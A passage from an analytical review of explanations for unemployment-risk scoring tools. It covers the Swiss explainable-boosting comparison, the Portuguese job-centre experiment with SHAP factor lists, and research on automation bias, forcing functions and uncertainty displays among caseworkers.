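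Several counterfactuals may be available, so the developers have to decide which one to display. Elena, for example, would also have been in the low category if she had been under 50 and had not been dismissed. A caseworker can use "under 50" to check Elena's record, but Elena can't act on it. Even a change that a jobseeker can make may be poor advice, because it may lower her score without changing her chances of finding a job. Thackshanaramana adds that two types of model can put a person in the same category now but require different changes from her.

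### Models that need no separate explanation

An employment service can avoid the weaknesses of SHAP and LIME by using a model that people can read directly, such as logistic regression or the newer explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM fits a separate curve for each characteristic, showing how risk changes with it, and adds terms for some pairs of characteristics. It scores a jobseeker by adding up the values from these curves and pair terms, so the factor list shows the actual numbers used to calculate the score.

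The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less well, which Räz tested on Swiss records with 57 characteristics per jobseeker. The models predicted who would receive benefits in each of the first twelve months of unemployment. Räz compared them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Räz developed the models on data up to 2018 and ran the final test on about 166,000 jobseekers from 2019.

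| Model | Directly readable? | AUC, 2015–2018 | AUC, 2019 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme gradient boosting | No | 0.7697–0.7750 | 0.7619 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 0.7607–0.7681 | 0.7593 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.7443–0.7523 | 0.7589 |
| Gradient boosting | No | 0.7670–0.7721 | 0.7504 |
| Random forest | No | 0.7490–0.7565 | 0.7435 |

In the test year, the EBM trailed the best opaque model by 0.0026, which means it would have put about 26 fewer pairs in the right order out of every 10,000. The gap was wider in the earlier years, at 0.0065 to 0.0090, but still small. The random forest, the type of model Flanders uses, did worse than the EBM in every year. Logistic regression almost caught up in 2019, but Räz could not explain why, so it would be unwise to read much into that result.

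Räz's data came only from administrative records, and some entries may date from after the point of prediction. That would make all the models look more accurate than they are, but it probably affects the comparison between them less than the absolute figures. On this evidence, a service that switches to an EBM loses very little accuracy and gets explanations that satisfy premise 1 almost automatically.

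Because the model was readable, its faults were also easier to find. The curve for previous income had sharp spikes and drops, so two people with nearly the same income could get noticeably different scores. An expert judged these to be artefacts. Räz smoothed the curves for income and several other characteristics, which modestly reduced the model's accuracy. A SHAP list for one jobseeker would have shown that income raised the score, but not that someone earning slightly more would have avoided the increase.

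It is less clear whether caseworkers could use such a model. A full EBM in this study had 57 curves and 30 pair terms, which is a lot to take in before an appointment. Räz found that developers could drop up to a third of the characteristics with little loss, and that a version with only five still had an AUC just below 0.74. But Räz did not test the explanations on caseworkers.

### Which errors each explanation could expose

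Each type of explanation gives a caseworker a chance to notice some errors and no help with others.

| What is wrong | Factor list | Counterfactual | Directly readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record is false or misleading | Yes, if it is among the factors on the screen | Yes, if the category depends on it | Yes, for any record that affects the score |
| An important fact is missing from the data | No | No | Only by showing that the tool doesn't use it |
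| The model has a fault, such as a spike in the income curve | Rarely | Sometimes, if a trivial change alters the category | Yes, though developers are more likely to spot it |
| The category depends on a tiny margin | No | Yes | Yes, if the caseworker also knows the threshold |
| The data and model are sound, but this person's prospects are different | No | No | No |
| The support linked to the category would not help | No | No | No |

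A "yes" also requires a caseworker who knows the truth or finds it out.

The fifth row probably covers a large share of the mistakes. When Räz set an EBM to identify 80% of the people who would become long-term unemployed, it classified only 63% of all jobseekers correctly. False records may account for some of the errors, but many people do better or worse than others with similar histories. Even a flawless explanation of how the tool classified them would give a caseworker no sign that the classification was wrong.

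## A field experiment with explained scores in six job centres

The most direct test of premise 2, that explanations help caseworkers tell wrong scores from right ones, took place in an EU employment service between October 2019 and June 2020. Caseworkers in six job centres used a new risk tool on real jobseekers, and in three of the centres the tool also displayed a factor list. Final decisions were no more accurate in those three centres, though they should have been if the lists worked as premise 2 requires.

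### A risk tool with and without reasons

The researchers did not name the service, but their screenshots are in Portuguese. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes what is almost certainly the same system at the IEFP, Portugal's national employment agency. Bell also worked on the experiment.

The agency already had experience with risk categories. *Predicting long-term unemployment in Portugal*, a project page from the Data Science for Social Good programme (DSSG), describes an older IEFP model that sorted people into high, medium and low risk. In *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020) studied when caseworkers using a risk tool distanced themselves from a decision and when they held on to it. They found that the promised benefits of data-driven decisions were complicated to achieve in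 a public agency. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding reasons to a kind of score that staff already knew.

The new tool used XGBoost, a gradient boosting method, to estimate each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. For technical reasons the researchers could not randomise individual caseworkers, so they randomised whole centres. Three centres with 79 caseworkers received the factor lists, and three with 77 did not. Within a centre, jobseekers saw whichever caseworker was available.

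All the caseworkers saw the risk score and the category, then kept or replaced the category and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021, eighteen months after the experiment ended, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

Each list contained six factors selected using SHAP. A high-risk jobseeker's list showed the six that had raised the score most, a low-risk jobseeker's showed the six that had lowered it most, and a medium-risk jobseeker's showed three of each. This is a reasonable way to expose false records, because a false entry that wrongly puts someone in the high category will usually have raised the score. But it also meant that a high-risk jobseeker's list contained only reasons to agree with the tool.

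According to Bell and colleagues, the lists were also meant to help caseworkers work out what might reduce a person's risk. The three published analyses measure accuracy and confidence, so they cannot show whether the lists led to better choices of support.

### The average effect

In the first published analysis, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) found that explanations slightly increased caseworkers' confidence in their final decisions and had a negligible effect on the quality of those decisions. Bell and colleagues described the same effect on quality as "somewhat negative".

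Either result counts against premise 2. Even if the average effect was negligible, the lists may have helped in some cases and done harm in others. A service that could tell these cases apart could show the lists only where they helped. The two later analyses looked for such differences between cases.

### Confidence when the reasons look familiar

In the second analysis, from 2022, Wan and colleagues asked whether a list makes caseworkers more confident when it agrees with what they already believe. The underlying tendency, called confirmation bias, is to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs or to interpret evidence in ways that favour them.

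The researchers inferred caseworkers' beliefs from their final assessments instead of asking about them. They used a regression that kept only the strongest predictors of those assessments. Seven characteristics remained, including age, an earlier spell of long-term unemployment, a contract that had ended, and a social integration subsidy. For each jobseeker, the researchers then counted how many of the seven were among the six factors that SHAP selected. They could do this in the centres without lists too, because they knew what each list would have contained.

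The researchers calculated how much more confident caseworkers were in cases with four or more matches than in cases with few or no matches, and then how much this gap differed between centres with and without lists. The difference was 0.284 points on the five-point scale when they compared four or more matches with none, 0.078 with at most one, and 0.028 with at most two.

The regression coefficients also give the average confidence behind these differences:

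| Matching factors | Confidence without the list | Confidence with the list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| At most one | 3.75 | 3.71 | −0.04 |
| At most two | 3.73 | 3.74 | +0.01 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |

Familiar reasons barely raised confidence. Most of the 0.284 comes from the first row, where caseworkers who saw none of the expected factors were a quarter of a point less confident than caseworkers who saw no list. This is the largest of the three coefficients, but the standard errors suggest that such cases were rare.

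Wan and colleagues regard the relative gain in confidence as unwarranted, because finding one's own beliefs in a list is not evidence that the score is right. This is plausible, but their analysis does not compare confidence with accuracy. The seven factors are also an imperfect guide to what caseworkers believed, since caseworkers had already seen the tool's category when they made the assessments. The researchers acknowledge that their model describes the combined judgement of algorithm and human, and five of the seven factors are among the nine characteristics they later found to drive the tool's predictions. Caseworkers may therefore have become less confident because a list looked unusual for this tool, which could be a sensible reaction.

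A second test in the same paper avoids some of this difficulty by using the characteristics that led caseworkers to depart from the tool. Those that led them to raise a category included non-EU citizenship and a background in Portuguese-speaking Africa. When caseworkers raised a category, a list with two or more of these characteristics was associated with a relative gain in confidence of 0.265 points, compared with a list with none. When they lowered one, the corresponding figure for characteristics that favoured lowering was 0.099 and less certain. If a caseworker changes a category because of a stereotype, a list that includes the same characteristic could make them surer of that stereotype.

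### When the list contradicted a belief about graduates

The third analysis, in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), examines the opposite situation and measures accuracy as well as confidence.

The researchers first used the centres without lists to find a characteristic on which the tool and the caseworkers disagreed. College education was the only clear one. The tool tended to give graduates a higher risk, while caseworkers tended to lower their category. The researchers inferred that caseworkers expected a college education to protect people from long-term unemployment.

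That inference is reasonable but not certain. Someone in the high category can only move down, so any characteristic that puts people there will tend to go with downward changes. In the 2022 analysis, for example, caseworkers were more likely to lower the category of people on the social integration subsidy, yet also more likely to give them a final assessment of high risk. A caseworker may also lower a graduate's category because she thinks the tool gives education too much weight, without believing that education reduces risk.

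The main comparison covers 5,728 cases that the tool rated high risk. An assessment counted as correct if the caseworker kept the "high" rating and the person became long-term unemployed, or if the caseworker changed it to medium or low and the person did not. The regression adjusted for the quarter of the year and for the risk score, because predictions with higher scores were more often right.

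Final assessments were 3.5 percentage points less accurate in the centres with lists among people for whom college education was not one of the top six factors, and 13.9 points less accurate among those for whom it was. The paper's main result is the 10.4-point difference between these gaps. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that it measures how the effect of showing a list depends on whether college education is on it.

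Comparing the gaps is useful because centres differ for reasons unrelated to explanations. If caseworkers in the three centres with lists had been a few points less accurate with everyone, the two gaps would be the same size and the interaction would be zero. The interaction is also unaffected if graduates' prospects are harder to predict, provided they are equally hard to predict in both groups of centres.

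### Which scores the caseworkers changed

Another regression separates the scores that caseworkers kept from those they changed. It reports differences in accuracy but no baseline, so the table below assumes that caseworkers without a list were right in 70% of the cases where they kept the score and college education was not a top factor. The other accuracy figures follow from this assumption and the paper's coefficients.

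| Decision on a high-risk score | Accuracy without the list | Accuracy with the list | Effect on accuracy, in points | Effect on confidence (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, college not a top factor | 70.0% (assumed) | 67.6% | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| Kept, college a top factor | 69.1% | 61.8% | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| Changed, college not a top factor | 26.7% | 29.0% | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| Changed, college a top factor | 53.5% | 34.3% | −19.2 | −0.06 |

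The loss is largest in the last row, where caseworkers saw college education on the list and overrode the score. The coefficient for the extra loss in these cases is −16.6 points, which is statistically significant by the paper's standard test. The corresponding coefficient for cases where caseworkers kept the score is −4.9 points, which could be due to chance.

Going by the first and third rows, part of the general shortfall may have a cause other than the lists. A kept score is right if the person stays unemployed, and a changed score is right if the person does not. If high-risk jobseekers in the centres with lists were slightly more likely to find work, kept scores there would be right slightly less often and changed scores slightly more often. The −2.4 and +2.3 fit this well, so the lists may have had no effect in these cases.

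The rows for college education differ in that accuracy is lower for both kept and changed scores. This suggests that caseworkers in those centres were worse at choosing which graduates' scores to change, since neither better job prospects for graduates there nor a greater willingness to override could produce this pattern. Wan and colleagues think the list drew caseworkers' attention to college education and away from other relevant facts. Their data fit that account but do not test it, since nobody recorded what caseworkers looked at or thought about.

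Caseworkers were also more confident when they kept a score with college education on the list, although these assessments were, if anything, less accurate than those made without the list. Caseworkers' confidence would therefore have been a poor guide for a supervisor deciding which files to check.

The table also shows that most overrides were poor. Changing a high-risk category improves accuracy only if the tool was wrong in more than half of the cases changed. Where college education was not a top factor, changed scores in the centres without lists were right 43.3 percentage points less often than kept ones. Even if kept scores had been right 90% of the time, changed scores would have been right less than half the time. Where college education was a top factor, the gap was only 15.6 points, and under the 70% assumption overrides did slightly more good than harm. So caseworkers may have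 known something useful about graduates, and the list seems to have made them use that knowledge less well.

Any comparison of kept with changed scores is complicated because the list can influence which scores caseworkers change. The people whose scores were changed may therefore differ between the two groups of centres. The 10.4-point result is more trustworthy in this respect because it includes all high-risk cases, whatever the caseworker did.

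### How much six centres can show

With six centres, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that get the lists. One standard test recalculates the result for all 20 choices to see how unusual the actual result is. Even if the actual result were the most extreme of the 20, the chance of a result that extreme in the same direction would be 1 in 20, or 5%. Counting equally extreme results in the opposite direction raises this to 10%, so the experiment could never have met the usual 5% standard in a two-sided test of this kind.

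The published analyses report much stronger significance because they draw on thousands of individual cases. In the 2022 analysis, for example, Wan and colleagues calculated chance levels by drawing individual cases at random, although the researchers had assigned whole centres. If caseworkers in the same centre share habits, managers or a local labour market, this method makes the results look more certain than they are.

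A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The 10.4-point estimate has a reported standard error of 3.0 points. If the difference in accuracy between graduates and others varied across centres with a standard deviation of five points even without any lists, the standard error would be about 5.1 points. With so few centres, the 95% confidence interval would then run from a loss of about 24 points to a gain of about 4. The five-point figure is a guess, but the published results don't rule it out.

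Wan and colleagues give two reasons to think that the centres were comparable. First, caseworkers in the two groups did not differ significantly in age, education, job tenure or gender. Second, the effect on confidence grew with the difference in the number of matching factors, which a simple difference between centres would not explain. But the number of jobseekers each caseworker saw per month did differ significantly between the groups. One large centre also had 62% of the control group's registrations during the experiment, so anything peculiar to that centre would affect every comparison.

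Randomising individual decisions would have given much more statistical power, but a caseworker who sees lists for some jobseekers may apply what she learns to the others. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a methods paper on trials of this kind, distinguishes randomisation by decision, by decision-maker and by group of decision-makers. It also covers whether studies measure how effects change as people keep using an algorithm. The job-centre analyses combine nine months of decisions, so an early loss of accuracy that later faded would look the same as a constant one.

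The pandemic began partway through the experiment. The tool had been trained on earlier records, and every jobseeker's first twelve months included part of 2020. High-risk assessments from the first half of 2020 were about eight points more accurate than those from late 2019, perhaps because more people stayed unemployed. The regressions adjust for changes that affected all centres equally, but not for a lockdown that hurt one town's employers more than another's.

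Internal rules also required caseworkers to look at the older model's assessment. A caseworker who changed the new tool's category may have been following the older model, and the reasons given for the new score may have influenced caseworkers less, or differently, because they had a second assessment. The results apply to a list of factors used where caseworkers see two scores, an arrangement most services would not introduce today.

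The third analysis also leaves out people like Elena, whose scores were too low, because it covers only those whom the tool called high-risk. Scores that are too low might be the errors a caseworker most wants to catch. The lists could have helped with such cases, and the 10.4 points would not reflect it. However, the first analysis found no appreciable gain overall, which gives some reason to doubt that the lists helped much.

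### When a disagreement could be useful

Wan and colleagues point out that disagreement between caseworkers and tools could improve decisions where caseworkers' beliefs contain information that the algorithm lacks, and that an organisation cannot know in advance whether disagreement will improve or worsen them. They do not conclude that services should prevent it.

Some evidence suggests that caseworkers have such information. *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared the Flemish tool's selection of jobseekers with selection by counsellors and by jobseekers themselves. Counsellors appeared to have valuable information about people's chances of finding work that the risk score missed. The relatively good overrides of graduates in the centres without lists also suggest this. But information about an individual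 is different from a general belief about graduates. If a jobseeker has a job offer that isn't in the register, her caseworker has a reason to override the score regardless of what the list shows about her degree.

The Portuguese-language screen did little to help caseworkers tell these situations apart. It showed that college education had raised a score, but not whether the effect was large or why graduates might have worse prospects in the data. Wan and colleagues suggest explaining how the model learned such a pattern, letting caseworkers feed their knowledge back into the system, and providing a way to settle disagreements between caseworker and model by examining the evidence.

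They also recommend telling caseworkers how their assessments turned out, which nobody did in the experiment. A caseworker who regularly moved graduates out of the high category could not find out, from the list or otherwise, whether she was right. A jobseeker's outcome is known only after a year, but a service could show staff the outcomes of earlier jobseekers, which the 2022 paper proposes as a way to improve their expectations. Neither paper tested whether this works.

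### No replication with caseworkers

The experiment tested a tool from 2019 and one kind of display. A counterfactual explanation, a directly readable model or a list of factors on both sides might have worked better. No one appears to have repeated the test with caseworkers since, and Wan's publication list includes related work but no replication.

The closest field study, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022), compared an algorithm that employees of a multinational fashion company could interpret with one they could not. It concluded that interpretability can lower performance, which makes the job-centre result less surprising. This support is weak, however, because employees in fashion do not interview the people their decisions affect.

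A later study, *Better Together?* (2024), tested explanations of a jobseeker tool on novices rather than caseworkers. Participants explored the explanations and then answered questions about Harald, a fictional waiter with knee problems who had been caring for his mother. They had to work out which group the system would put him in, what support he would get, and whether he could correct his data or appeal. These questions test whether people understand how the system works. Someone could answer them all correctly without knowing whether the system was wrong about Harald, and premise 2 requires a caseworker to recognise such errors.

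## Automation bias, selective adherence and displays meant to prevent them

Caseworkers' decisions in the six-centre experiment were no more accurate when they could see the reasons for a score. Experiments in medicine, policing, recruitment and child welfare help explain why. People can mishandle a tool's advice in several ways, and a display that reduces one kind of mistake can increase another.

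### Four caseworkers and their mistakes

People show automation bias when they follow a tool's output despite contrary information available to them (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the tool did not flag it (an error of omission).

Suppose a tool rates Marek as high risk. His caseworker makes an error of commission if she sends him on a three-month course even though he has just shown her a signed contract for a job that starts in two weeks. A second caseworker makes an error of omission after seeing that the tool rates Sofia as low risk and not reading the rest of Sofia's file, which contains a doctor's note that she can no longer do her old job. In both cases the contrary information was within reach. Accepting a wrong score is not automation bias if nothing contradicts the score.

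Algorithm aversion is reluctance to follow a tool even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, often after seeing it make a mistake. A third caseworker remembers a man in the low-risk category who was still out of work two years later. She now ignores that category and holds monthly meetings with people who would have found work without them.

Selective adherence means following a tool's output more readily when it agrees with one's own beliefs or stereotypes. A fourth caseworker sees the same high-risk score for two electricians with the same work history. He accepts it for the one born abroad and lowers the other's category.

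Override rates can help distinguish these patterns. Automation bias lowers the override rate when the tool is wrong, and algorithm aversion raises it when the tool is right. Selective adherence may leave both rates looking normal on average, so an evaluator has to calculate them separately for the groups the stereotype concerns, such as migrants and non-migrants.

### How often people follow wrong advice

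The most striking figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps somewhat exaggerate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably improved the radiologists' accuracy. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), a more recent experiment, found that clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

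Other experiments find much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets were better than the public at rejecting incorrect advice, but they were not better to a similar degree at accepting correct advice.

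The type of task may account for part of this variation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* observes that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits and in diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth at the time, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where nobody can. A risk score is a forecast, but it rests on records that a caseworker can check. Caseworkers in job centres could therefore show both problems, trusting the data too much and dismissing the prediction too readily.

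### Advice that fits a belief

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in Dutch experiments. *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI* (Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues, 2025) cites these experiments as a warning for public services. Participants read a prediction of how well teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

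In the first study, with 605 participants, and the second, with 904, people followed the algorithm's advice no more readily than the expert's. But participants in the second study were more inclined to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third study had 1,345 participants, all civil servants, and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suspected that officials had become more cautious after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. This is plausible, but the evidence for selective adherence in these experiments still comes from people who were not recruited as officials. The test for automation bias was also narrow, because it showed only that people did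 not defer to an algorithm more than to an expert. They could still have deferred too much to both.

Dutch police officers behaved more like the participants in the second study. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave officers advice from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Favouring advice they already agree with isn't necessarily a mistake, since an officer's judgement may contain real information, but it means a correct recommendation is unlikely to change a prejudiced officer's mind.

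In a larger experiment on discrimination, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. About a third decided alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest received advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

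Both AIs came with an explanation, based on LIME, that graded each of an applicant's characteristics. Someone using the generic AI could see, for example, two plus signs next to "male" and two minus signs next to "female". The researchers had also warned these participants that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. A test of premise 2 could hardly be easier, because participants could see the fault on screen and had been warned about it. Yet they followed the generic AI just as readily as participants followed the fair one.

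Participants didn't follow either AI very closely. When two applicants' overall grades differed by two points, participants chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Even so, the advice affected whom participants chose. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the bias in favour of Germans.

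The study is less clear about selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much without an AI as with one. They may have acted on their own preferences throughout, with the AI's advice separately shifting their choices toward what it recommended. The experiment also had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether the explanations made things better or worse.

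### A readable model and its large mistakes

Premise 2 can fail even when people can read the model directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) showed that seeing a model's workings can make people worse at spotting errors.

In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw how the model calculated its price and others saw only the result. The model appeared to use either two or eight characteristics, but the researchers made both versions predict the same prices, so only the display differed. Everyone could see all eight characteristics of each apartment.

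The first ten apartments were ordinary, but the last two were odd. One, for example, had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's predictions for these two were badly off. Participants who saw the workings of the two-characteristic model were better at guessing what it would predict. But participants who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes on the odd apartments. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

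The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the readable display disappeared. In the fourth, it reappeared for some participants but not for those who also saw a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual.

The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and the reason to doubt the price was in plain view. Caseworkers know more about their subject, but they may have much more to read than a regression with eight weights. Showing them all 57 curves of Räz's explainable boosting machine might fully satisfy premise 1 while making premise 2 less likely to hold.

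### What the child-welfare screeners noticed

The best case for human override comes from child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who resisted miscalculated risk scores when deciding which hotline calls to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 11,802 referrals from before and after August 2016, when the county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20. Some scores were miscalculated because the tool treated parts of a family's history as zero when the records showed otherwise.

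Staff caught many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with around 30% of the others. The outcomes support these choices. Within this band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and for only 15% of the other families investigated.

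Staff did not show a similar ability to spot scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the tool labelled calls as mandatory investigations and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all calls with this label and 57% of those that should not have had it. The difference shows that staff resisted the faulty scores to some extent, though a call could still deserve investigation without the label.

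The study points to several conditions that may have helped. Staff heard the call and could also look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs from them were wrong. They had learned to assess calls before the score was introduced. The tool also gave no explanation of its scores. A list of factors might have exposed the false zeros, but staff might instead have trusted the list and stopped reading the records.

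The staff may never have noticed anything wrong with the scores. If they read the records and made up their own minds, their decisions would agree with the correct scores, because those scores came from the same records. The protection would then come from their work independent of the tool. An employment service that wanted the same protection would need to keep the original records easy to access and let new caseworkers practise without a score. Otherwise the protection could fade as experienced staff leave.

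*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) drew on research across many fields and found that people's judgements about when to depart from an algorithm were typically wrong. Allegheny County seems to be an exception.

### Judging first and being made to pause

A service can require caseworkers to record their own assessment before they see the score. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a procedure that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Other versions delay the advice or the explanation, or ask people why the advice might be wrong.

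*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three forcing designs with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, though they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Later results are mixed. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to follow misleading advice. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. I give this last result extra weight because predicting what a person will do is closer to a caseworker's task than most laboratory exercises.

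According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), forcing functions made people less likely to follow correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. This matters more when a tool is accurate, because there are more correct predictions to reject. For the tool that gets 830 categories right and 170 wrong, if a compulsory pause raised the override rate by ten percentage points for wrong categories and three for right ones, caseworkers would correct 17 more errors but introduce about 25 new ones. The pause would therefore increase errors in this office, even though it would reduce them in an experiment where half the advice is wrong.

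Recording a judgement first may also make predictions more accurate. Bauer and colleagues cite a German comparison of predictions about jobseekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm was more accurate than either caseworkers or jobseekers on their own. Relative to it, caseworkers were too pessimistic and jobseekers too optimistic. Combining caseworkers' assessments with the algorithm could be more accurate than using either alone. This requires an independent assessment, so the caseworker has to make hers before she sees the score. If her first judgement rests on a stereotype, though, recording it will commit her to that judgement.

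If writing down a first assessment took two minutes, a Greek counsellor with 665 clients would need about 22 hours to do it once for each client. People also tend to dislike these procedures. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier evidence that users often found the designs that most reduced overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. A service could reserve the extra step for scores near a threshold, where a small error can change the category, but none of these experiments tested that.

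### Showing uncertainty

Telling people how sure the model is takes almost no time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which people made better decisions with information about a prediction's uncertainty than with the prediction alone. A newer comparison, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), found weaker evidence in visual reasoning tasks, where most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction. Participants who also saw predicted probabilities had the highest accuracy and recovered from the most errors, but the differences between the types of support were not statistically significant.

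These results only partly apply to job centres. In a typical experiment, the AI gives a verdict, such as pass or fail, and the probability is extra information, whereas a risk score is already a probability. The experiments are therefore mainly relevant to services that show caseworkers only a category, and they suggest that these services should also show the score and the nearest threshold.

A wide margin of error around Elena's 45% would give her caseworker a reason to put more weight on her own account. He still would not know whether her risk is higher or lower than 45%, and he might use the doubt to justify following his prior beliefs. The studies above do not show which he would do.

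### Warnings about errors and missing data

The closest evidence for flagging odd or incomplete records comes from the message about unusual apartments, which removed the disadvantage of the readable display. A service could generate similar messages automatically. For Elena, a note that her file contains no health information might prompt a caseworker to ask about her back. The same system would not flag her missing shifts, because six months of steady employment looks normal. Flags also lose their value if they appear in nearly every file, as they might in a service with patchy records.

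A more general warning may help too. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested instructions for people who selected job applicants with an AI dashboard. Participants who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Reminding participants that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. Those who checked more also tended to select more suitable applicants, though this correlation doesn't prove that the extra checking caused the better choices.

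The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had less effect, perhaps because it was about fairness and gave participants no reason to think the advice would cost them money. A caseworker can at least act on a warning that names a checkable error, such as an out-of-date work history.

### Feedback on past decisions

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never found out whether they or the AI had been right. They asked for feedback and for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, but Gaudeul and colleagues did not test either measure.

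Feedback could backfire if it mainly covers the tool's failures. Research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that people rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, although giving them some control over it can counter this. A caseworker who hears only about low-risk clients who stayed unemployed may start to ignore the low-risk category, like the caseworker who already does. She would also need to see the cases the tool got right and how her own overrides turned out.

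An employment service has to wait a year for such outcomes, and they partly reflect the help it gave. Reviewing a few old files each month would take less time than adding a step to every meeting, but it would work best for errors in the records, which a reviewer can confirm without waiting for the outcome.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit, which may help explain why explanations so often fail. If checking is nearly as much work as solving the problem, people will tend to accept the advice. A route drawn through a maze is a good explanation because anyone can see at a glance whether it crosses a wall. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants in total found that explanations reduced overreliance only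 where checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

By this standard, a factor list does little to help a caseworker check the prediction. Seeing that age and earlier unemployment raised Elena's score doesn't make it easier to work out whether she will still be unemployed in a year. But the list can make it much easier to check the data, because Elena can confirm or correct an entry like "Worked throughout the past six months" in seconds.

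Designers could make this easier still by linking each factor to the record behind it, with its date and origin. Research on chatbots gives this some support. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an earlier finding that explanations can increase reliance on a language model's answers, but sources can help people reject incorrect ones. A link to a register entry resembles a source more than an explanation. Such links would have helped the Allegheny staff, who had to find the correct history themselves, but they can't help when the register is wrong and the jobseeker doesn't mention the error.

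### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a factor list into a paragraph of prose. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which general users found such narratives more convincing than the underlying SHAP explanations in 93% of cases. The narratives also tended to improve people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but they did not change whether people agreed with it.

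Marusich and colleagues then tested whether narratives improve decisions. Each of 320 participants judged 20 individuals from real datasets, predicting either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. All participants saw predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model the researchers used in March 2025. Some saw only the predictions, while others also read explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

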